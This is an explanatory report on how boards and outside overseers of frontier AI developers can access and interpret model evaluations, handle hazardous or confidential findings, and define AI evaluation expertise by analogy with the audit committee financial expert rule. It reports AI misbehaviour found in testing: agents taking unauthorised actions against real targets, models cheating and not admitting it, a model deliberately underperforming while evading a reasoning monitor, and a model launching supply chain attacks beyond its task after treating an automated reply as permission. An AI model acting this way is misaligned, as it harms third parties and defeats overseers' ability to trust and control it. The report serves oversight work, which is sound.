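Researchers first worked out the differences for outside auditors. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) trace part of this work to Bucknall and Trager, who were among the researchers proposing "structured access" in 2023. Under that arrangement, outsiders study a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights.

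Casper, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) described several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should disclose which kind they had, because readers need to know this to interpret a result properly. Charnock and colleagues adopt the black-, grey- and white-box levels and treat time separately, since a tester who has the weights for three days may learn less than one who has black-box access for a month.

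### From a demonstration to the training data

In a supervised demonstration, an employee uses the model while the director watches. The director can learn roughly what the model does when things go well. But the employee usually picks the task, so the director can't tell how often the model fails or how it responds to less favorable prompts. It helps if the director brings a few of their own prompts.

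A director who uses the ordinary interface can find out whether the product refuses obviously dangerous requests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this level of access, and that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee now looks too strong, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Testing through a chat window also misses a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, but some of the most worrying results for Astra came from long tasks with tools.

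Developers can remove safeguards either by supplying a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, or by switching off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous activity. Testers can then estimate what a criminal could get from the model after defeating its protections. They have to attack the complete product to find out how hard those protections are to defeat.

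Removing safeguards can make the test itself dangerous. UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two. OpenAI explained in August that UK AISI had given the agents live internet access to make the exercise more realistic, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it.

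Records of a model's reasoning and tool use show how it reached a result. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked. A tester who sees only the finished task may therefore credit the model with a skill it lacks. Records can also show differences between models that a total hides. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol in replayed coding tasks, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

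Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, however. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed on purpose. In a different test, Astra carried out some attacks without writing any reasoning, but a monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. An overseer should therefore ask for records of both the model's reasoning and its actions.

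Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Testers use it to find out whether someone who stole the model, or a customer, could bring out abilities that prompts don't reveal, though it doesn't show how likely anyone is to try. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this at full scale. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download, its own staff did the fine-tuning, and outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. A board committee could commission the same kind of review without needing direct access to the model.

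Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. Researchers can search them for patterns linked to honesty or lying, or alter them to uncover behaviour that prompting alone doesn't reveal. This may be the most direct way to investigate whether a model is hiding something, but researchers still have to show that a pattern they label "lying" actually corresponds to lying.

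With the training code and data, an expert can investigate how training shaped the model. For example, a search of the training data might have shown whether Astra was trained on ExploitBench's answers, which questioning the model could not settle. But the data can't show how the finished model behaves, so this access works best alongside tests.

The table gives rough estimates of the effort needed to answer one well-defined question, and the main security risk.

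| Access | Skill and time | Security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised demonstration | No special skill; about an hour | Very little, since an employee stays in control |
| Ordinary interface | Some practice with AI models; a few hours | Someone could steal the login or reveal the product early |
| Safeguards removed | A specialist in biology, cyber attack or a similar field; days or weeks | The tester or the model could cause real harm |
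| Records of reasoning and tool use | Someone who can read code and logs; hours for a sample, weeks for a full set | Records may contain dangerous instructions or company secrets |
| Fine-tuning | Machine learning engineers with large computers; weeks | The process can produce a more dangerous model |
| Activations or weights | Researchers who study models' internals; weeks or longer | Someone could reconstruct parts of the model or steal it |
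| Training code and data | Engineers who know how developers train models; weeks | Competitors could copy methods, and attackers could find gaps in safety training |

### What outside testers have received

OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to probe GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). OpenAI later told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that more than 100 outside testers had worked with snapshots of GPT-4o for several months.

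Government institutes also test models before release. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to UK AISI. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final release candidates of o3. Access to both lets testers check whether a problem in an early version is still there at launch.

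UK AISI has sometimes been able to do much more than prompt a model. In one project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor safety. UK AISI could also have individual protections switched off, which helps a tester see which ones work.

Testers have often had less time than they need. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. They write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. But the developer may change the model so much in 20 days that the testers assess a version that nobody releases.

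Even generous access can be incomplete. During UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated hacking exercises. A director who hears that outside testers "had access to the model's reasoning" should ask whether they had the full text or summaries, and how much was missing.

### How the test settings change what a result means

On September 28, 2026, UK AISI published results for a pre-release version of Astra. It had given Astra a security-testing task in a simulation and counted how often the model went beyond the task to complete a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

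UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such attacks, so customers should see a rate much lower than 29.2% if the classifiers work. The figure is more relevant to a director worried about the classifiers failing, or about internal projects that run without them.

The instructions also affected how often Astra completed attacks. When UK AISI specified that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still did so, but only occasionally. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. If a person had answered "no", Astra might have completed far fewer attacks.

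UK AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. This could have raised the rate as well as lowered it, since a model might take more liberties if it thinks nothing is real.

OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the rate of malicious actions against outside targets was at most 12% in the UK AISI exercise. A completed supply chain attack on an outside target is a malicious action, so the 29.2% rate for such attacks must come from a different set of runs. A director who received both figures would need to know what had changed between the tests before concluding that Astra had become more dangerous.

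Unlike the September test, which measured what Astra chose to do, a later UK AISI test called Zero Energy measured what it could do when told to attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building a well-defended simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and Sol in none.

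A board summary saying that both Astra models "broke through a hardened network every time" would be true but would leave out important test conditions. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside.

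The tests may also have understated what the models can do, since larger budgets, better supporting software or a human helper could have improved the results. UK AISI stressed that it had measured only the models' minimum capabilities. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A director judging the release would also need results for the public version.

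### Should directors use the model themselves?

No public source appears to show an outside director or trustee of a frontier developer personally testing a model before its release. This is weak evidence that it never happens, since boards rarely publicise how they work. Executives who sit on boards, such as Altman, presumably use their companies' models before release, but they can't provide an independent check on themselves.

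The closest account is *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* by Nathan Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer. Labenz tested GPT-4 for two months in 2022, before its release, and then contacted a member of OpenAI's board who had seen a demonstration of the model but had not used it. She was confident she could get access if she asked. Labenz writes that OpenAI removed him from the testing group for talking to outsiders and told the director not to trust him, and that she decided to pursue the matter internally. This is only his side, and he does not report whether she later tried the model.

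Labenz's experience also illustrates the best argument for directors testing models themselves. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a "safety" version of GPT-4 that it expected to refuse every category of unsafe request. According to Labenz, the model did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. A director with a login could have discovered in a minute, without technical knowledge, that the model did not match OpenAI's description.

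Giving a model real work for an afternoon also helps a director follow discussions of refusals or tool use, and gives them some sense of how much the model has improved on the previous one.

But personal testing is much better for finding a fault than for ruling one out. One bad answer disproves a claim that the model always refuses, while 20 good answers are consistent with a failure rate of about 14%. That figure holds only if the director chose the prompts at random from everything users might ask. Directors will probably ask about subjects they know, and few of them know what a skilled attacker would try.

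An inexperienced tester can also make a model look weaker than it is. Labenz complains that other testers repeatedly underestimated GPT-4, mostly because their prompts prevented it from reasoning step by step. If OpenAI's chosen testers made this mistake, a director trying the model for an afternoon could easily make it too. A director also couldn't reproduce a test like Zero Energy in a chat window, since GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete it.

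A vivid session with the model may then outweigh better evidence. A director who has watched it refuse ten dangerous requests may struggle to take seriously a table showing that it fails to refuse such requests 6% of the time.

The risk of a leak depends on which version of the model a director uses. Using the ordinary interface on a company laptop adds little risk, but anyone who stole a director's login to a helpful-only model could use that model to plan an attack. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened access to them, and giving each director access to the less protected versions would partly undo this work. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, so its staff might be able to see what a director was trying to check.

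### Testing on a director's instructions

For most questions, a director will learn more by telling a skilled tester what to do than by testing the model personally. The director might ask staff to run the same 200 tasks with the classifiers on and off and report both rates, or to repeat a test with instructions that forbid internet access. Ideally, the director would first write down which result would count against release, so that nobody can move the threshold afterwards.

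Such tests can be cheap to run. At the median cost of $168, 12 runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. But building a new test can take months. UK AISI spent five months working on Zero Energy. A committee that thinks of a new kind of test a week before a release will usually have to settle for a variation on an existing one.

The main weakness of this approach is that the staff may report to the executive whose summary the director is checking. They could choose easy prompts or give up too early without meaning to mislead anyone. The director can reduce this risk by keeping some prompts secret until the test starts, watching part of it, and asking for the complete records. Using testers who work for the overseer would reduce the risk further.

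It still makes sense for directors to spend an hour or two using the ordinary interface to try the version the company plans to release. This may help them ask the testers better questions. If the model does something strange, directors should normally order a proper test before drawing conclusions. If its behavior flatly contradicts what management has told the board, directors can raise that immediately.

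## Sharing findings that are dangerous or secret

A director who asks for the complete records of a test may receive a working attack on a web browser, or advice on making a virus more dangerous. Managers are right to restrict who can read this material. But the same restrictions can help a manager who doesn't want the board to look closely at a weak test.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four reasons for redacting the company's risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic adds that it may have others. When a passage is redacted, an overseer should ask which reason applies, because the remedy depends on the reason.

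### Reasons for withholding a finding

An information hazard is a true finding that could help someone cause harm if it spread. In cybersecurity, these hazards often end once someone fixes the flaw, but in biology and chemistry they can last for decades because a toxin can't be patched. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with OpenAI to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It found a way to take over the computer the agent was using, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) outlines the attack. A committee that can't yet see the details of a cyber finding should therefore ask when the fix is due and read them then, but it still needs to know how serious the flaw is before it decides on a release.

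Details of how a company trains its models or guards their weights are valuable to competitors and thieves, but overseers rarely need them. For instance, to judge whether last year's tests still apply to a new model, a director needs to know roughly how much more computing power went into it, but knowing the exact training method adds little.

Overseers can often use counts instead of reading private conversations. Anthropic may withhold confidential customer information from its trust, but it could still report how many conversations it checked and what it found. It reported this in August 2026 for a group of contractors who had used its models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters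 off* (2026). Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A director could understand these results without seeing what anyone typed, and could then ask how many unflagged conversations staff had read.

Legal privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers and their advice, but it doesn't make the underlying facts secret. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, staff can write a log of what the agents did, and the lawyers can give their opinion on liability in a separate document. An outside adviser can then read the log without risking the privilege that covers the lawyers' opinion.

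A test result can also move the share price of a publicly traded developer. If managers learn that the next model will be three months late, anyone who knows could profit by selling shares. But boards of listed companies regularly hear news like this, and the company records who knows and forbids them to trade until it has told the market. Trustees and advisers can accept the same ban, so market sensitivity is a poor reason to keep a safety finding from them.

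The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also leaves out "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". Withholding them from the public makes sense, because readers might take a rough number as final. Overseers should still see them, because testers may be franker about their doubts in an early draft.

### What a committee can learn without the recipe

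Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps people with one difficult stage of making a biological weapon. It recruits 40 biology graduates and gives them a harmless task that requires similar skills. Twenty use the model and 20 use only the internet. Twelve of the model users succeed, compared with five of the internet-only group. In three of the successful sessions, the model suggests a shortcut that the company's experts have never seen in print.

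An attacker would gain very little from hearing the conclusion that the model probably helps, and companies already publish similar statements. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It also thought the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but admitted that this was much less clear than for earlier models. A conclusion becomes dangerous when it is too specific. Naming the difficult stage could tell an attacker where to start, and the committee can vote without knowing which stage it was.

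Most of the evidence is safe to share too. The committee can have both success rates, 60% and 25%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, which runs from about 6 to 64 percentage points because the groups are so small. The transcripts are dangerous to share because three of them contain the shortcut.

The committee can also learn a lot about the procedure without seeing the instructions for the task. Members can ask how the company chose the volunteers, which version of the model the volunteers used, how long they had, and whether the people scoring the results knew who had used the model.

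A committee with this information could reasonably decide that the result is worrying but imprecise, and delay the release until the company has run a larger trial. The committee could not judge whether the harmless task was a fair substitute for the real one, or whether the shortcut would work outside the test. Someone has to read the full records to answer those questions, but that person doesn't have to be a director.

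### Working methods and their costs

| Method | How it helps | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reading room | Keeps papers off personal laptops and inside the building | Members have to travel, and may not be allowed to take notes away |
| Numbered copies | Let the company trace a leaked document | Work only after a leak, and not if someone retells the contents |
| Security clearance | Lets a person see classified material | Can take months, and the government decides who gets one |
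| Redaction by a stated rule | Removes only the dangerous or secret passages | Readers can't check whether the company followed the rule |
| Trusted reader | Checks the full text for everyone else | Takes weeks, and everyone depends on the reader's skill and independence |

A reading room works well for a 20-page report but badly for 5,000 transcripts. For large collections, a company could give members a locked-down laptop that lets them search the files but not copy them.

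A redaction rule should be specific enough to apply to a particular passage. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The second criterion makes sense for public reports but shouldn't apply to reports for directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

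Companies should also show every place where they have removed material. The contents page of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 lists an "[Appendix redacted]" between two other appendices, so an overseer at least knows to ask for it.

### METR as a trusted reader

GovAI points out that risk reports still rely largely on what a company reports about itself. METR has checked three of Anthropic's risk assessments against material that the public can't see. The first covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own unauthorised actions contribute to a later catastrophe.

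From August 2025, a small METR team could compare the full draft with the redacted one. Anthropic also gave the team a draft critique by an internal team and sample data from its alignment tests, and let them question staff. Anthropic asked METR to consider how much it had redacted, whether its stated reasons for the redactions were right, whether it had balanced secrecy fairly against openness, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The last question is the most useful to an overseer, who needs to know whether the full text would change the decision.

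METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's report small, accurately marked and justified on balance. The only redacted details that mattered to METR's assessment were how much more computing power Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4 than earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic kept these details secret but, at METR's suggestion, said publicly that it had shared them with METR.

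METR also learned by asking questions. Anthropic first told it that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this by checking the redactions, because Anthropic's own first answer was wrong.

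METR acknowledged that it could not verify the computing estimates. It had wanted to interview employees separately to check the company's answers, but could interview only one. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement but changed nothing.

The second review covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly supports these decisions but corrects some of the reasons given for them. One of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own security. METR thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. This time Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, which METR hopes to avoid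 in future.

METR did not check whether Anthropic should have included other information that the company had shared only in private. An overseer should therefore not take METR's approval of the redactions as approval of everything the company left out.

The three reviews took between four and ten weeks. When METR (2026) published the second one on March 12, Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks. METR was confident in its conclusion partly because that period had brought no major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. A committee deciding whether to release the model would not have had that evidence.

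### Leaks and weak evidence

Anthropic's recent experience shows why companies worry about people with access. In April 2026, after an outside tip, it found that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reported that they could use Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks. Part-time overseers bring other risks: they may read papers on a train or keep them on another employer's laptop, and their names are public, which makes them easier to target.

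But Anthropic has also committed to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Five trustees would add at most 2.5% to the number of readers, so fear of a leak is a weak reason to refuse them. Anthropic could reasonably insist that the trustees read the reports on a company device. It would have a better case for withholding a biological procedure that only three scientists have seen.

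Secrecy can also hide poor evidence, as METR found in its third review, published in May (METR, 2026). To assess whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed the model met its threshold. One survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR saw the survey itself. The lowest answer, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then followed up with them. One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's public statement about the 16 was inaccurate, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR still agreed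 that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Publishing the survey questions would hardly have helped an attacker.

Epoch AI found a similar problem with the biology tests in several developers' model cards. Example questions were usually available for the question-and-answer tests, so readers could interpret the scores. For the other kinds of test, developers gave too little information for readers to do so. METR can't fill this gap. It acknowledges that it lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons, and it did not review the February report's two sections on them.

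In August 2026, Anthropic redacted an entire incident from its next risk report. The company had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the draft for omissions. The model rated the incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and wrote that the company could have published a less detailed version. There is reason to doubt a model's judgment of evidence about its own family, but Anthropic called its criticisms fair.

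Anthropic's trust can request an outside review of any risk report. It had not requested one for the report discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (TheZvi, 2026), which recommends that it do so next time. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Either the board or the trust can decide that the omissions are this serious. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so trustees who want those comments before they approve a report may have to insist on waiting.

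### Acting on a classified result

Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Directors can see classified results only if they have a clearance and the government agrees that they need the information.

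NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, so that Anthropic could act on what the agency had learned. The list's classification level allowed NNSA to share it with the company's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. The company tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, and NNSA checked whether it had judged them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic by August 2025.

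A committee without clearance could ask for similar help. Before the tests start, it could agree with the agency on a few questions that have short, unclassified answers: which version of the model the agency tested, whether the model provided serious help that people can't already get elsewhere, and whether the agency objects to a release with the proposed safeguards. Members can act on these answers without learning what the model got right. If the agency objects, they can hold the release until a cleared official confirms in writing that the company has fixed the problem.

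They would still have to trust officials whose reasoning they can't examine. A second cleared reader, chosen by the committee and acceptable to the government, could at least tell them whether the unclassified answers match the full results.

Time may be a bigger problem. About 16 months passed between NNSA's first tests and the news that Anthropic was using the classifier, and Anthropic released several new models in that time. If NNSA hasn't tested a new model before the committee has to decide, members should treat the nuclear risk as unresolved, even if managers assure them that earlier classified tests went well.

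## Defining the expertise an overseer needs: the audit committee model

If one person reads dangerous records on behalf of a committee, the committee needs a way to tell whether that person can understand them. US law already requires boards to address this question for company accounts. Since 2003, a listed company has had to tell investors whether its audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its financial reports and outside auditor, includes a financial expert.

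### The financial expert rule

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 407 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to make public companies disclose whether their audit committees include a financial expert. The SEC did so in what is now Item 407(d)(5) of Regulation S-K, its list of what public companies must tell investors. Each year, a company must name an expert on its audit committee and state whether that person is independent, or explain why it has none.

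The board decides who qualifies as the audit committee's financial expert. *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), lists five attributes, and one person must have all of them. The expert must understand accounting principles and financial statements, internal control over financial reporting, and the work of an audit committee. They must be able to assess how a company applies accounting principles to estimates, accruals (income and costs recorded before money changes hands) and reserves (amounts set aside for expected losses). They must also have prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated accounts about as complex as the company's own, or have actively supervised people who did.

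A person can acquire these attributes by working as a finance chief, controller or auditor, or in a similar job, by actively supervising someone in such a job, or by overseeing or assessing how companies and accountants prepare and audit accounts. "Other relevant experience" also counts, but the company must briefly list it.

Few people would accept the title if it made them easier to sue, so the rule includes a safe harbour. The named person does not become an expert for any other legal purpose, such as liability for a misleading share offering, and takes on no greater duties or liability than the committee's other members. The other members' duties also stay the same, so they can't leave the accounts to the expert.

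Congress had pointed the SEC toward a narrower definition. The statute (*Disclosure of audit committee financial expert*, 2002) told the SEC to consider whether a person had experience preparing or auditing the accounts of comparable companies and working with internal accounting controls. The final rule also accepts people who have only analysed accounts or supervised others, and it requires only an understanding of controls. *CFO* magazine attributed the change to corporate complaints and noted that even Warren Buffett and Alan Greenspan could now theoretically qualify. The research director of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) called the standard "somewhat loose".

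Even if the definition of a financial expert was loose, it changed boards quickly. The share of S&P 500 boards that identified a financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004, according to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005). Some boards probably just gave the title to directors they already had, but nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees in 2004 were also new to the board.

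### Independence and money for advisers

An expert can do little without independence and help, and Rule 10A-3 covers both (eCFR, *§ 240.10A-3 Listing standards relating to audit committees*). Audit committee members must be directors and may not take consulting, advisory or similar fees from the company, apart from pay for board work. The ban also covers fees to a member's spouse or to a law or consulting firm in which the member is a partner. A newly listed company such as Anthropic has a year to make every member independent.

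The committee appoints, oversees and sets the pay of the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. It can also hire lawyers and other advisers when it decides it needs them. The company must pay for the auditor and advisers, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a weaker right, because the Foundation's full board decides what resources are reasonable. Stock exchanges must not list a company that fails to comply, though the company gets a chance to correct the problem.

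A developer's audit committee might be able to use this power to check models. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that most S&P 500 companies have assigned technology matters such as AI to an existing committee, usually the audit committee. If a board made model safety one of the audit committee's duties, the committee could argue that Rule 10A-3 entitles it to hire an evaluator at the company's expense. The rule gives no such right to a separate safety committee, so the board would have to write one into that committee's charter.

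### Evidence on financial experts

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. They measured how much each company's share price moved, relative to the wider market, over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when the new director had accounting expertise but did not react when the director had other financial experience, such as running a company. The gains were concentrated in companies that already had fairly strong governance. DeFond and colleagues concluded that expertise helps only when both the expert and the company are in a position to use it.

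*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* examined 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001, mostly by small Nasdaq companies. It found that share prices rose significantly when the new member had financial expertise. But the announcements were voluntary, so companies may have publicised the appointments they expected investors to like.

Share prices reflect what investors expected, which can be wrong. Research on companies' accounts is more mixed. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* (Carcello, Hollingsworth, Klein and colleagues, 2006) found that financial experts reduced the manipulation of reported earnings in companies with weak governance, and that other kinds of good governance could substitute for an expert. This is hard to reconcile with the share price results, in which companies with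 strong governance gained most. *The effect of audit committee performance on earnings quality* (Lin, Li and Yang, 2006) found no significant link between financial expertise and whether a company later had to correct its earnings.

None of this proves that experts cause better accounts, because companies choose their directors, and a company that recruits an accountant may also be improving its controls in other ways. The most useful finding for defining AI expertise is the difference between accountants and other financial experts, which suggests that a board should look for people who have done the work themselves.

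### A draft definition for AI

The table adapts each financial attribute for someone who has to judge tests of a frontier model.

| Financial expert | AI evaluation expert | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understands accounting principles and financial statements | Understands how developers train and test models, and how evaluations fail | Knows why a low score may reflect weak elicitation |
| Can assess estimates, accruals and reserves | Can assess the judgement calls behind a result | Can argue for or against counting a refusal as a failure |
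| Has prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated comparable accounts, or actively supervised this | Has designed, run or audited dangerous-capability evaluations or red-teaming of comparable models within the past two years, or actively supervised this | Has found a flaw in a test and worked out how it changed the result |
| Understands internal control over financial reporting | Understands the safeguards, monitoring and security around a model | Asks which tests the monitors do not cover |
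| Understands audit committee functions | Understands what the committee can demand and decide | Knows when to order another test and when to leave a choice to management |

Managers have similar discretion in making accounting estimates and interpreting test results. A bank's managers have to guess how many borrowers will default, and an AI developer's managers have to guess how much better a criminal would be than their own testers at getting dangerous help from a model. Someone who has made such guesses will usually know which assumptions could change the answer.

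The word "comparable" matters in the requirement for experience because a person who has tested a shopping chatbot for rude replies has evaluated an AI model, but may not know how to test whether an agent can break into a network. Few people have tested models for all three of the main risks (biological, cyber and loss of control), so the company should name the areas its expert knows, and the committee could hire advisers for the others.

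The accepted routes could include running evaluations at a developer, an outside testing group or a government institute, actively supervising such work, or assessing developers' safety reports. For every route, the company should publish the relevant experience. Companies don't reliably disclose this voluntarily. In a review of the top 25 companies, Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board* found that only a third highlighted cyber expertise in a director's biography, and only a handful of those specified how the director gained it.

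### Three candidates

A professor of machine learning who has spent 15 years on methods for training image-recognition systems understands how models learn and would quickly notice a test with too few runs. But if she has never tried to get dangerous behaviour out of a frontier model, she lacks the required experience. Researchers in her field aim for a high score on a fixed set of questions, whereas a dangerous-capability test can miss a capability because the testers gave up too early. A colleague whose laboratory spent last year testing language models for deception might qualify if he also understood safeguards and committee work.

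A former general who commanded a cyber unit knows how attackers plan an operation, and could tell a committee whether a simulated network resembles a real one. He is also used to asking who has authority to stop something. He probably knows less about how instructions, refusals or extra reasoning affect a model's score. Unless he has actively supervised tests of AI models, he would be a valuable member of the committee but not its evaluation expert.

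The chief executive of a software company is the hardest case. Her engineers test AI models before building them into products, so she could claim to have supervised evaluations. In its 2003 release on the financial expert rule, the SEC explained that active supervisors must take part in resolving the same kinds of problems as the people they supervise, not just have those people report to them. She doesn't qualify if she has only approved her engineers' budgets, but she might if she spent weeks with them working out why a coding agent had deleted files. Her experience would still be limited to that kind of risk.

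A committee with all three might understand most of what it read but have no member who meets the definition. Under a rule like the SEC's, it would have to disclose that and explain why. A good explanation would be that it has no evaluation expert but has hired an independent one for every major release.

### Objections

Accountants work from shared principles, but AI has no settled equivalent. Two competent evaluators could disagree, for example, about whether METR should have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure. Without a standard, each developer makes many of these choices for itself, which makes an expert more useful. The lack of a standard also makes false claims of expertise harder to expose than they are in accounting, so the definition should be based mainly on work the person has done.

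Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, perhaps within a year. Someone who tested chatbots in 2024 may have little experience with agents that work for hours and use tools. The two-year limit helps, but the expert should also take part in a few evaluations each year. Ordinary director training is a poor substitute. In Hong Kong, where listed companies must disclose director training, 86% of it consisted of reading or self-study, and only a third of the large companies in a Grant Thornton review covered AI or cybersecurity, according to The Standard's *Fewer than 1pc of HSCI large‑cap directors have AI‑related expertise*. Some knowledge lasts longer, such as knowing to ask which version of a model the staff tested.

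A stricter definition of expertise leaves fewer candidates, many of whom have ties to developers. People mostly learn to test frontier models by working at developers, at outside groups that need developers' permission to test, or in government. Paul Christiano's career fits this pattern, and his appointment to OpenAI's committee came with recusals. Vacancies are also scarce. S&P 500 companies appointed 364 new independent directors in 2026, fewer than one per board, according to Spencer Stuart (2026).

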